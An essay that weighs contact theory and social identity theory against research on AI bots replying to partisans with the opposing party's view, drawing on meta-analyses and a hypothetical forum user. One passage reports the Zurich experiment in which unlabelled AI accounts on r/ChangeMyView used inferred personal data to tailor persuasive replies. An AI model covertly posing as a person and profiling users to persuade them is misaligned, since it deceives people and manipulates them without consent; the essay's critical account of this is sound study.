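# Cross-Party Contact and Echo Chambers: What Contact Theory and Social Identity Theory Predict for AI Replies from the Other Side

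## The question and how engagement is measured

A cross-party reply is an answer to someone's political comment from a supporter of the opposing party. On social media, such replies mostly happen by accident, when two strangers read the same thread. Since at least 2017, researchers have proposed arranging them deliberately, out of concern about echo chambers, where people mostly meet and answer others who share their views. Computer scientists have designed algorithms to connect users of opposite leanings, and Twitter reportedly considered something similar in 2018, according to *Integrated or Segregated?* (2024), a study of Reddit replies by Xia, Monti and colleagues.

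With language models, people can get a reply from the other party's side without a stranger willing to write one. Suppose that Dana, who votes Democratic, writes in a general news forum that Republicans want to starve public schools. Within a minute, an AI system that somebody set up to answer partisans with the other side's view replies to her comment. It makes the Republican case for school choice, politely and with a source. Dana might then take part in a Republican community, return to a Democratic one and post more there than she used to, or close the app and not come back for a month.

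### Four forms the reply could take

The AI system could post from an ordinary-looking account, with no label. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments in the released archive. For some of the comments, the Zurich team had other language models infer the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from old posts, and tailored the argument to fit. The bots argued against whatever the poster had said rather than for a party, but a covert partisan account would work in much the same way.

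Hidden bots can erode users' trust, largely regardless of whether the bots' arguments succeed. After the experiment came to light, Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked in a post whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users who lose that trust may post less everywhere. Some already have reason to be suspicious. A company that examined talk about Georgia's 2026 race for governor attributed as many as one in four replies on X, in some periods, to inauthentic accounts, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). That figure relies on the company's own classification, and an inauthentic account is not necessarily an AI.

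The same reply could come from a labelled partisan bot, an account marked as an AI that argues the Republican side. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that the effect in its title held even when users knew that the bot was an AI. An AI label may also make little difference to how well a bot persuades. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one, though almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them did weaken its effect. A partisan label probably reveals some of that intent, so it is riskier than a plain "AI" tag for anyone hoping to change Dana's mind. We can't tell from this experiment where she would post afterwards.

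Dana could also open a chatbot herself and ask to talk to a Republican. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) call this synthetic contact in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. The chatbot plays a typical member of the other party, and the user tries to learn how that party thinks. People who choose to open such a chatbot are presumably more curious about the other side than people who get an unrequested reply. The chatbot can also play a Republican who agrees with the user. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to adopt the participant's own party or the opposing one, and separately to agree or disagree, so a Democrat could meet a Republican who shared her view.

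Finally, a neutral assistant could volunteer the opposing case. When Dana asks for help wording her comment, the assistant could add the best Republican objection without speaking as a Republican. It is unclear how far developers want assistants to do this. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a default of balanced information and no unsolicited persuasion, and one of the character traits used in training is that the assistant does not think it is its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. In the company's test, which paired requests from opposing political perspectives, its models Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the other side in 46% and 35% of responses. An assistant that did so every time would be a milder intervention than a bot in Dana's replies, and she might hardly notice it.

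### Two expectations, and a dispute about the starting point

People who favour AI replies from the other side expect them to break echo chambers. Their reason is contact theory, which holds that interaction between groups reduces prejudice under favourable conditions. Others expect the replies to backfire and strengthen party loyalty. They can appeal to social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-image from their groups and want those groups to compare well with others.

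Both sides assume that echo chambers exist, but researchers disagree about how closed online communities are. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, of which 76 support the existence of echo chambers, 27 have mixed results, and 26 offer little or no support. Much of the disagreement comes from method. Researchers who use platform data to map who follows or reposts whom tend to find tight clusters of like-minded people, while those who survey people about everything they read and watch tend to find a good deal of variety.

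These findings can all be true of the same person. Somebody may repost only Democrats, argue with Republicans every day and watch a middle-of-the-road newscast in the evening. Reposting usually signals approval, while a reply can be an attack. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of direct replies between partisans in a 2020 sample crossed party lines, and that crossing was associated with more toxic language. For many users, then, the new thing about an AI reply from the other side would be its politeness.

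Whether cross-party replies weaken an echo chamber also depends on how the term is defined. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) uses a common definition, "like-minded users predominantly interacting with each other", and does not treat the condition as bad in itself. On that definition, more cross-party replies weaken an echo chamber almost automatically, provided that users answer them. Hartmann and colleagues also describe a stricter account, from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which members of an echo chamber have learned to discredit outside voices. If Nguyen is right about a given community, its members will dismiss the Republican bot without considering what it says, and counting replies would not detect this.

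### Five outcomes that people run together

"Breaking an echo chamber" can mean changing any of three behaviours or two attitudes, and a reply could change some without changing the others. The behaviours are out-party engagement (a user's activity in the opposing party's communities or with its members), in-party engagement (the same for the user's own party), and total engagement (all activity on the platform, political or not). The attitudes are warmth toward the other party and opinions on issues such as school funding.

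The behavioural measures do not trade off against one another. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Dana and another Democrat, Sam, received the same AI reply.

| Comments in 30 days | Dana before | Dana after | Sam before | Sam after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican communities | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Democratic communities | 20 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Non-partisan communities | 18 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
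| Total | 40 | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| Republican share of partisan comments | 9.1% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 0% |

Dana's out-party engagement has risen by half and her in-party engagement by 60%, so her balance between the parties has barely moved. Reading only the first row would suggest that the reply drew her out of her echo chamber, and reading only the second would suggest the opposite. Mostly she is posting more. People tend to do this after a reply from anybody, and Xia and colleagues call the pattern feedback-boosted engagement. The share in the bottom row suggests that Sam has retreated entirely into his own party, but he is posting less there too and is disengaging altogether.

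Any study of "engagement" therefore has to specify what it counts. Xia and colleagues count comments in communities that lean left or right, comparing the 30 days before a reply with the 30 days after. Their main outcome is whether the user posted more in the other party's communities after the reply than before, so Dana's one extra comment would count the same as fifty. They also exclude comments that other users voted below zero. This is a sensible way to keep out trolling, but it also excludes a Democrat's polite comments if Republicans vote them down because the writer is a Democrat. The measure also misses people who read without commenting.

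Behaviour is also a poor guide to attitudes. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which feeds that leaned towards the opposing side increased engagement without improving people's reported understanding of that side. Feelings and opinions can also move in different directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links the use of ChatGPT in writing posts to wider gaps in expressed political position and less hostility between the camps.

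### Reading the numbers

Researchers mostly measure warmth with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between a person's rating of their own party and their rating of the other party. If Dana, a Democrat, rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 20, her gap is 60 points. If she later lowers her rating of Democrats to 70, the gap shrinks to 50, even though she likes Republicans no better than before. A smaller gap and warmer feelings toward the other party are therefore separate findings.

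To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into standard deviation (SD) effects, often written *d*. They take the difference between two groups' averages and divide it by the normal spread of the ratings:

*d* = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

In one of the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, which is still cold, while Democrats who had chatted with a bot about cats and dogs rated them at 17.0. The standard deviations were 22.3 and 19.8, which pool to about 21. Dividing the 12.2-point difference by 21 gives *d* = 0.58. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group would be warmer toward Republicans than about 72% of the second. That percentage is only a rough guide, because many people answered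 zero and the ratings therefore don't follow a bell curve.

Effects in SDs mislead when the divisor changes, so it helps to have the points as well. In another experiment in the series, the team measured the same people before and after a conversation and reported a rise of 4.3 points as *d* = 0.37. That implies a divisor of about 12, which is most likely the spread of individual changes rather than of the ratings. As a result, a gain about a third as large in points looks nearly two thirds as large in SDs.

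Whether a difference shows an effect of the reply depends on how people came to receive it. Platform records show what users did without being prompted by researchers, but users who get cross-party replies differ from users who do not. Dana may have received a reply because she was posting heavily that week, which would also explain why she turned up in more communities. Xia and colleagues saw signs of this: on average, activity in the other party's communities had begun to climb before the reply arrived. Researchers can adjust for past activity and political leaning because both are in the records, but they cannot adjust for influences the records don't show, such as a new Republican brother-in-law. A factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder, and Xia and colleagues say they could not rule out unobserved ones.

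Random assignment deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. With enough people, each group has about the same share of furious posters and new brothers-in-law, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the treatment. The comparison group determines what the result means. In the chatbot experiment, some Democrats played the video game Space Invaders instead of chatting. They rated Republicans at 17.1, almost the same as the cats-and-dogs group did, so chatting with an AI did not by itself produce the warmth. For an AI reply on a platform, the corresponding comparisons are an AI reply from the user's own side and no reply at all. Without the same-side reply, researchers could mistake the ordinary lift from getting any reply for an effect of hearing from the other party.

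Experiments also miss whether people choose to respond at all, which is probably the outcome platforms care about most. Participants in online studies have generally agreed to finish a task, and they cannot scroll past a chatbot as they would past a reply. In two of their experiments, Lira Luttges and colleagues excluded anyone who sent the chatbot no messages, under a rule set in advance. That is reasonable in a test of what conversation does, but on a platform Sam might be one of the people who send nothing.

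## Contact theory and the trials that tested it

Contact theory goes back to *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), by the American psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport argued that the effect of contact between groups depends on the conditions. In his account, contact reduces prejudice when members of a majority and a minority meet as equals in pursuit of common goals, and more so when institutions approve of it and people come away with a sense of common interests. His student Thomas Pettigrew later summarized this as the four conditions researchers now use: equal status, common goals, cooperation between the groups, and the support of authorities, law or custom.

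Equal status only has to hold during the encounter, so a surgeon and a hospital porter can be equals in a choir. People who share a goal often cooperate, but not always. Two salespeople on commission may both want their shop to survive and still compete for every customer.

Dana's exchange with the Republican bot would meet few of these conditions. She wants readers to believe that Republicans are starving public schools, and the bot's comment would make them doubt it, so the two have no common goal and nothing to cooperate on. A platform that runs a labelled bot gives the contact some official backing, which a covert account lacks. Equal status is hard to define between a person and an AI system.

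### The proposed routes and what they imply for engagement

Researchers have proposed several ways that contact could lower prejudice. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025), a review of randomised trials, lists four from a 1998 article by Pettigrew: people learn things that correct their negative beliefs; they behave decently toward someone from the other group and then revise their attitudes to match; they make friends; and they reconsider the norms of their own group. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa) also names empathy and lower anxiety about meeting the other group.

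All of these explain prejudice. Allport was not trying to predict where people spend their time, so any prediction about engagement needs extra steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. For Dana to post more in Republican communities, the exchange has to go well and she has to think better of whoever replied. That good opinion has to spread to Republicans in general, which researchers call generalization. Then her warmer view of Republicans has to lead her to post in their communities when she could be doing something else.

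The routes also differ in what they imply for out-party engagement. Lower anxiety gives the clearest reason to expect more of it. If Dana has stayed out of Republican communities because she expects abuse there, a courteous reply might make her willing to try one. Friendship would draw her back to the particular person she liked, and if that was a bot, she might talk more with the bot and still not visit Republican communities. Knowledge could make her want to hear more of the argument for school choice, or it could make her feel that she has now heard it.

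The theory predicts much less about in-party engagement. If contact makes Dana question her own side's norms, she might post a little less among Democrats, or post as often but more gently. The theory also gives no reason to expect her to leave the platform after a pleasant exchange. It therefore predicts that out-party engagement will rise, in-party engagement will hold steady or fall slightly, and total engagement will hold steady or rise. The size of the expected rise in out-party engagement depends first on how much contact changes attitudes, and estimates of that effect have fallen considerably.

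### How the estimated effect shrank

The most influential meta-analysis of contact, by Pettigrew and Linda Tropp in 2006, pooled the results of 515 studies, with more than 250,000 people, into one average effect, which Lowe converts to 0.43 SD. But only a small fraction of those studies assigned contact at random. In the rest, people who already liked the other group may have sought out its members.

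In 2019 Paluck and colleagues limited their review of contact research to randomised experiments that measured attitudes or behaviour after a delay. The 27 they found had an average effect of 0.39 SD in favour of contact. However, the less precise experiments had larger effects, and the three with a detailed analysis plan filed in advance averaged 0.016 SD.

Publication bias would produce that pattern. Suppose the true effect is 0.08 SD and a researcher puts 50 people in each group. The estimate will have a standard error of about 0.2 SD, so it has to reach about 0.39 SD, nearly five times the true effect, to be statistically significant. If researchers write up only their significant results, nearly all the small studies that readers can find will be overestimates. Researchers can also create significant results within a study through p-hacking, for instance by measuring six outcomes and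 building the article around the one that reached significance.

Lowe tried to get around both problems by starting from public registries, where researchers describe an experiment before they analyse it. Lowe searched 2,483 registrations, identified 53 eligible experiments, and found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe counted only outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary. In the 25 experiments that isolated contact, for example by comparing mixed sports teams with single-group teams, the average effect was 0.08 SD. In those that combined contact with something else, such as job training, and gave the comparison group nothing, it was 0.13 SD. Neither set showed the usual signs of publication bias. However, results are missing for twelve eligible experiments, and if disappointing results are harder to find, the true average could be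 lower.

In a newer review, *Reducing Prejudice*, Clochard (2026) found a larger average effect of 0.29 SD across 209 outcomes from 61 papers on face-to-face contact. The review included studies whether or not the researchers had registered their plans, and the average for registered studies alone was 0.15 SD. Clochard also found signs of publication bias and p-hacking. One statistical correction for these problems reduced the overall average to 0.24 SD, and another, which is deliberately conservative, reduced it to 0.17 SD.

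| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them randomised | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised experiments with delayed measurement | 0.39 |
| Lowe | Preregistered experiments that isolated contact, primary outcomes only | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised face-to-face contact | 0.29 |
| Clochard, registered studies | The registered part of the same set | 0.15 |

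Registration explains much, but not all, of the gap between the last three rows. Clochard used the main outcomes that each article reports, and included both experiments that isolate contact and experiments that combine it with other things. Lowe applied the stricter rules about which results count to 13 registered studies that an earlier draft of Clochard's review also covered, and this lowered the average effect from 0.12 SD in the draft to 0.04 SD. Lowe's set also includes online experiments, which had larger effects, so leaving them out would widen the gap.

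Lowe's figure is the better guide for somebody planning a new programme, because planners have to choose their outcomes before they see the results. An effect of 0.08 SD is small. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people would choose anyway, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effect would be a rise of 4 percentage points, from 50% to 54%. On the feeling thermometer, the effect would be 1.7 degrees, using the standard deviation of about 21 points found among Democrats in the chatbot experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues. A platform would need roughly 2,450 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect in a trial.

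The effects also vary around the average of 0.08. Lowe estimates that in a new setting the true effect would most likely fall between −0.2 and 0.35 SD, and that about a quarter of new programmes would do harm. Clochard describes backlash as rare, since only 8 of the 209 outcomes were significantly negative. Both can be right, because a slightly harmful programme will seldom produce a statistically significant result.

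### Allport's conditions did not predict success

If Allport was right about the conditions, experiments that meet all four should have larger effects. In Lowe's set, the face-to-face experiments that met all four had, if anything, slightly smaller effects than the rest, and those that were also long averaged about 0.05 SD. In two Norwegian experiments, soldiers shared assigned rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. They had the same rank and tasks, and officers enforced cooperation. In one experiment, soldiers who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomised school seating charts, so pupils spent several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. The researchers studied more than two thousand pupils and detected no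 effect on discrimination or friendship.

Judging whether an experiment meets the conditions is partly a matter of opinion, and nearly all researchers think their own experiments do. Clochard therefore had online participants read descriptions of the 61 designs and rate them on each condition from 0 to 100. No design came close to full marks. Experiments with more positive encounters had somewhat larger effects, while those with stronger common goals had smaller ones, the opposite of what Allport would have expected. Together, the characteristics Clochard examined, from participants' age to the length of contact, accounted for less than 30% of the variation in effects.

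Comparisons across experiments are weak evidence, though, because a youth camp and an army barracks differ in far more than their common goals. Experiments that vary one condition and hold the rest constant give Allport's theory more support. In Mexico, researchers had supporters of opposing parties work together on a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count and others that only one partner's would. Both versions immediately made people more tolerant, but the effect lasted only when both partners' answers counted. In an Indian factory, Hindus who worked in teams with Muslims became more favourable toward them only where the job required constant coordination, even though mixing lowered output in those jobs.

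So the conditions probably help but are not enough. Clochard's odd result on common goals may also come from a narrow range of ratings. They ran from 43 to 86 out of 100, so the review includes hardly any contact between people with opposed aims. A political argument in public would probably score well below 43, so we can learn little from the review's average about what happens when a bot contradicts Dana in front of her friends.

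What people do during an encounter may matter more than who they meet. In a Florida experiment that Lowe re-examined, canvassers went door to door and either discussed transgender people with residents, asking them to take a transgender person's perspective, or talked about recycling. The discussion raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and similar later experiments found effects about half that size. Only some of the canvassers were transgender, so the effect of the conversation could be separated from the effect of contact. Meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and nothing detectable after that. Most of the effect seems to come from having a well-designed conversation, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI system could lead one.

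### Warmer toward teammates, much less so toward the group

Pettigrew and Tropp reported that contact improved attitudes toward the people met and toward their whole group about equally, and even toward groups that took no part. But in preregistered experiments that measured both kinds of outcome, Lowe found that effects on the outgroup in general were 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. Only a dozen comparisons support this estimate. Clochard found a smaller gap in the same direction, with effects on the whole group still clearly positive.

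Mousa's football experiment shows the gap in behaviour. The Islamic State had driven Christians in northern Iraq from their homes, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur teams of these Christians for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players or additional Christian players of similar skill. Local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues, and teammates had to cooperate to win, so the design came close to Allport's ideal.

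Mousa then tracked the players' behaviour and found that Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the season, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week. This was partly because they had kept their old teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

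Little changed away from football. All players received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and an invitation to a mixed dinner with dancing. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims as much as before for what Christians had suffered, although they agreed more that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary.

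Lowe found something similar in an earlier experiment in India that randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams. Those whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. They also traded and made friends with other-caste men outside their team, but these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network.

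For engagement, training with the same Muslims again resembles Dana answering the same Republican again. Going to the restaurant in Mosul resembles joining a Republican community full of strangers, which is the outcome Xia and colleagues count in their Reddit study. On this evidence, a good exchange could lead to a long, friendly thread but no visits to the other party's communities. The online case is more hopeful in one respect, because Dana can open a Republican forum with a click. Mousa points out that the trip to Mosul took time and fuel and was stressful, which may be why so few people's behaviour changed.

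People may fail to generalize because they treat the person they liked as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. Meeting more members of the group could make subtyping harder. In another Indian experiment that Lowe describes, Hindus worked either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one partner produced stronger social and economic ties, but only working with different partners changed beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed behaviour toward them in general. A bot with one name and personality is more like the single partner, and Dana might become fond of it without thinking any better of Republicans. Psychologists also disagree about whether it helps to keep group membership in view during contact, which is a question in social identity theory.

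Engagement is a behaviour, and the two reviews disagree on whether contact changes behaviour as much as it changes survey answers. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found effects almost 0.1 SD smaller when the outcomes involved real money or observed behaviour. Clochard compared outcomes across a larger set of studies and found slightly larger effects on behavioural measures than on surveys. Lowe's comparison is better controlled because it holds the experiment constant, and it suggests that warmer survey answers will overstate the change in users' behaviour.

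### Why online contact looked stronger

In Lowe's review, online contact had effects about 0.25 SD larger than face-to-face contact, which is the review's most favourable result for AI replies. No other characteristic of the experiments predicted their results as consistently. The difference remained after Lowe adjusted for the length of contact and for when researchers measured the outcome. But it comes from only seven online experiments, six of which used nothing but text messages.

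Lowe suggests three explanations. People may feel less anxious behind a screen, so the encounter goes better. Online experiments may also be easier to run well, with participants paying more attention to the task and the follow-up questions. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is easier when the survey follows an obviously arranged conversation. If lower anxiety is the reason, some of the benefit should carry over to a platform. Any effect of closer attention would carry over poorly, since Dana is reading a thread rather than doing paid work for a researcher, and any effect of wanting to please researchers would not carry over at all.

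The groups involved may also matter. Six of the seven online experiments brought together supporters of opposing parties; in one, a conversation about the 2020 US election reduced animosity by 0.36 SD, measured three days later. About 15% of Lowe's 41 experiments, or six, dealt with political affiliation, so every experiment on party in the set appears to have taken place online. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the medium or the type of prejudice made the difference. Hostility toward the other party might be easier to reduce than hostility between castes or religions. But the seventh online experiment, on religion, also had strong positive effects, which is some evidence that the medium matters. Either explanation is fairly good news for online contact between Democrats and Republicans, as long as participants weren't just being polite to the experimenter.

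### When contact lowered the wish to mix

Lowe's cricket leagues assigned both teammates and opponents at random, which made it possible to compare the two kinds of contact. Having teammates from other castes had strong positive effects on behaviour, while having opponents from other castes had negative effects, though Lowe calls the negative estimates imprecise. Competition within a team did no such harm. Lowe paid some players for their own performance and others for their team's, and mixed-caste teams worked equally well under both schemes. Being on the same side seems to matter more than avoiding competition.

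In Mousa's study in Iraq, matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches. Players on the all-Christian teams, who met Muslims only as opponents, became neither more nor less prejudiced. A bot that argues with Dana is closer to an opponent than to a teammate, so these results give less reason for optimism than those for mixed teams.

Even friendly contact can reduce people's interest in more of it. In *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) studied a 12-week support programme for vulnerable young people in Lebanon, about half of whom had no friend from the other nationality. Participants were randomly assigned either to classes that mixed Lebanese with Syrian refugees or to classes with only their own nationality. The classes met in small groups for two hours a week, followed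 ground rules about respect, and worked on joint tasks. Contact had little effect on prejudice, and it made participants less willing to attend later social events with the other group. In an earlier version of the study, which Lowe summarises, contact reduced attendance at an event about the other group's culture by five percentage points, mainly because fewer Lebanese attended.

Mousa and colleagues also taught some of the classes empathy, and others health and nutrition. The empathy lessons reduced prejudice modestly without making anyone less willing to attend later events. In mixed classes, however, they made the drop in willingness larger. Two measures that sound helpful may therefore not help more when combined, for example when a reply from the other side also asks the reader to be more understanding.

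Lowe, working with Arkadev Ghosh and others, found a similar drop at two-week youth camps in India. Hindu and Muslim boys joined teams that were either half Muslim or one-fifth Muslim. More contact made campers 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from the other religion, and the drop again came from the majority group, the Hindus. Yet compared with boys who stayed at home, Hindu campers scored 0.15 SD better and Muslim campers 0.1 SD better on a broad index of relations between the groups, and new friendships across religious lines lasted at least a year.

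One explanation is saturation, meaning that people who have just spent weeks with the other group may have had enough of it for now. The camps fit this idea fairly well, since some contact seems to have helped and more contact seems to have hurt. But saturation does not easily explain why the drop came from the majority in both countries, because members of a minority usually meet the majority all the time and should have had enough first. In the 2025 version of the Lebanese study, Mousa and colleagues point instead to explanations that fit the drop among the majority better: threatened status and bad experiences among the Lebanese, and dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs.

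The explanations lead to different expectations for AI replies. If saturation is the problem, one reply to Dana is harmless, but a bot that answers her every day could leave her with no desire to talk to real Republicans. If the problem is threatened status, even a single reply could put users off, mostly those whose party dominates the forum, because they may feel that the bot is intruding.

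## Social identity theory and why exposure might harden loyalties

Threats to a group's status may explain why friendly contact put off the majority in Lebanon and India, and they are central to social identity theory. The theory grew out of experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel began around 1970 at the University of Bristol to see how little it takes for people to favour their own group.

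### Favouring a group that barely exists

In the best-known versions, Tajfel grouped schoolboys at random but told them the groups were based on how many dots they thought they had seen on a screen, or on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing points worth money between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. Hornsey (2008) points out in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* that members of these groups never interacted, that the groups would not exist after the session, and that nobody could profit from his own choices.

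On one page, the options ran from 7 points for a boy in one's own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 each, to 19 for one's own group and 25 for the other. The last option gave one's own group the most points but put the other group ahead. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that participants in such studies favoured their own group and cared more about a large lead over the other group than about the largest sum for their own. They also cared about fairness, which limited the favouritism. They still favoured their own group when researchers openly assigned the groups at random.

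Participants may have guessed that an experimenter who divides people into groups expects them to act on the division. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always conform to it. They also argue that if a hint is enough to make groups compete, their readiness to compete needs explaining.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later offered a stronger objection, that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. In a 1993 experiment, they found that the favouritism largely disappeared once participants knew their own payment was fixed. Partisans on a forum have a similar incentive, since other Democrats may upvote Dana for defending them, so she might behave the same way under either explanation. Giving a stranger fewer points is also much milder than hostility.

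### What Tajfel and Turner proposed

Tajfel and Turner assume that people want to think well of themselves and that they judge their groups by comparing them with other groups. Because these groups are part of their self-image, people want them to look better than other groups in the comparisons that matter to them.

This happens only when people feel that they belong to the group, the situation allows a meaningful comparison, and the other group is one they would compare themselves with. In an experiment by Turner, 144 students in groups of three discussed an issue and then rated their own group's work against another's. Arts students, who thought that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group more than science students, who did not think so. By the same logic, Dana is more likely to feel competitive about school funding, which she cares about, than about corn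 subsidies.

American parties meet the conditions well. Tajfel and Turner describe two football teams that finish first and second in their league. Nobody disputes which team did better, but the next season could reverse the order, so they remain rivals. Democrats and Republicans are in a similar position before every election.

When a comparison makes their group look worse, people can leave the group, change the terms of the comparison or compete directly. Suppose the Republican bot shows Dana that a school-choice programme helped poor pupils. She could stop posting as a Democrat, which would lower her in-party engagement. She could decide that teachers' pay is the better test of who cares about schools, and would probably look to other Democrats for agreement. Or she could go into a Republican community and argue. This could count as more out-party engagement on Xia and colleagues' Reddit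 measure, even though Dana had become more hostile.

Tajfel and Turner warn against assuming that groups which set themselves apart must be in conflict. People can think less of another group without being hostile to it. Tajfel and Turner do expect hostility when one group blocks another's efforts to compare favorably, though they call this an untested prediction. A bot that disputes Dana's claim that Democrats are the ones protecting schools comes close to blocking such an effort.

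### From a visible opponent to a stronger party identity

Tajfel and Turner's theory leaves open when people think of themselves as group members. Turner addressed this with self-categorization theory, which he set out in *Social Categorization and Self-Concept* (1985) and in a 1987 book with four colleagues. Dana is a Democrat, a parent and a baseball fan, and which of these comes to mind depends on her habits and on how well the category fits the situation. Party fits well when a Republican gives her a Republican argument about schools, but hardly at all when the same person gives her a recipe.

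Once party is salient, Dana thinks of herself less as an individual and more as a typical Democrat, a shift that Turner called depersonalization. She also sees the other person mainly as a Republican. Tajfel and Turner describe a range of behaviour, from old friends who respond to each other as individuals to soldiers in battle who respond only to the uniform. The closer people are to the soldiers' end, the more alike members of the other group seem to them.

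To harden loyalty, a reply has to make party identity salient and also threaten the group, for example by implying that Democrats are foolish or dishonest. Ellemers, Spears and Doosje (2002) argue that people with weak ties to a threatened group tend to distance themselves from it, while committed members tend to affirm it. Sam, who stopped posting almost everywhere in the earlier example, could be a less committed Democrat than Dana.

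However, *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* cites recent research suggesting that dislike of the other party may predict partisan behaviour better than attachment to one's own. Someone who votes Democratic mainly because she can't stand Republicans has little loyalty to harden, but she may still answer the bot angrily.

The final step is a change in the group's norm. According to self-categorization theory, people conform to their group's norm, which depends on the other group they are comparing themselves with. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) used the theory in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* to predict that a group facing risk-takers will shift toward caution.

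The theory expresses this with the meta-contrast ratio, which measures how typical a member is:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference from the out-group ÷ average difference from fellow members

Suppose three Democrats support school choice at 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and three Republicans at 7, 8 and 9.

| Democrat's position | Average difference from Republicans | Average difference from other Democrats | Ratio |
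|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.67 |

The Democrat at 3 is the most typical. The Democrats at 2 and 4 differ equally from their fellow Democrats, but the one at 4 is closer to the Republicans and is therefore the least typical of the three. Moving toward the opponents lowers a member's standing more than moving the same distance away from them.

In this example the most typical position is still 3, as it would be with no Republicans in view. But if the only Republican in view is a moderate bot at 4.5, the ratios become 1.67, 1.5 and 0.33, and the Democrat at 2 becomes the most typical. So the formula implies that a moderate bot could shift the norm more than an extreme one.

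But the theory uses the same kind of comparison to explain whether people think in terms of groups at all. With Republicans at 7, 8 and 9, the average difference between the parties is 3.75 times the average difference among the Democrats. With the moderate bot it is only about 1.1 times, so party may not come to mind. A "Republican" label would bring it to mind anyway, so a moderate bot with a party label is riskier than it sounds. These ratios are only arithmetic, and real people respond to more than positions on a scale.

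### Why anonymity can strengthen a group

In the 1990s, Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes developed the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) to explain how anonymity affects behavior. Anonymity hides the differences between people, so if a group identity is salient, they follow the group's norms more closely, whether those norms are polite or rude. If they think of themselves as individuals, anonymity can instead free them from the group. This account differs from the common view that anonymity causes online hostility by removing people's restraint.

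In a 1990 experiment, Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee had small groups of students discuss social and political issues by computer. Some students sat in the same room, while others sat in separate rooms and could not see one another. The researchers encouraged some to think of themselves as group members and others as individuals. Students in separate rooms moved furthest toward the group's norm when thinking as group members, and did not move toward it when thinking as individuals. In 1998, Postmes and Spears pooled 60 studies of anonymity and found that anonymous people tended to conform more to the norms of the situation. They found little evidence that anonymity causes a general loss of restraint.

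On Reddit, Dana may know nothing about an account except its username and the comment it has just posted. If the comment is a Republican argument, she has little besides party to judge the account by. A few personal details would give her something else to respond to.

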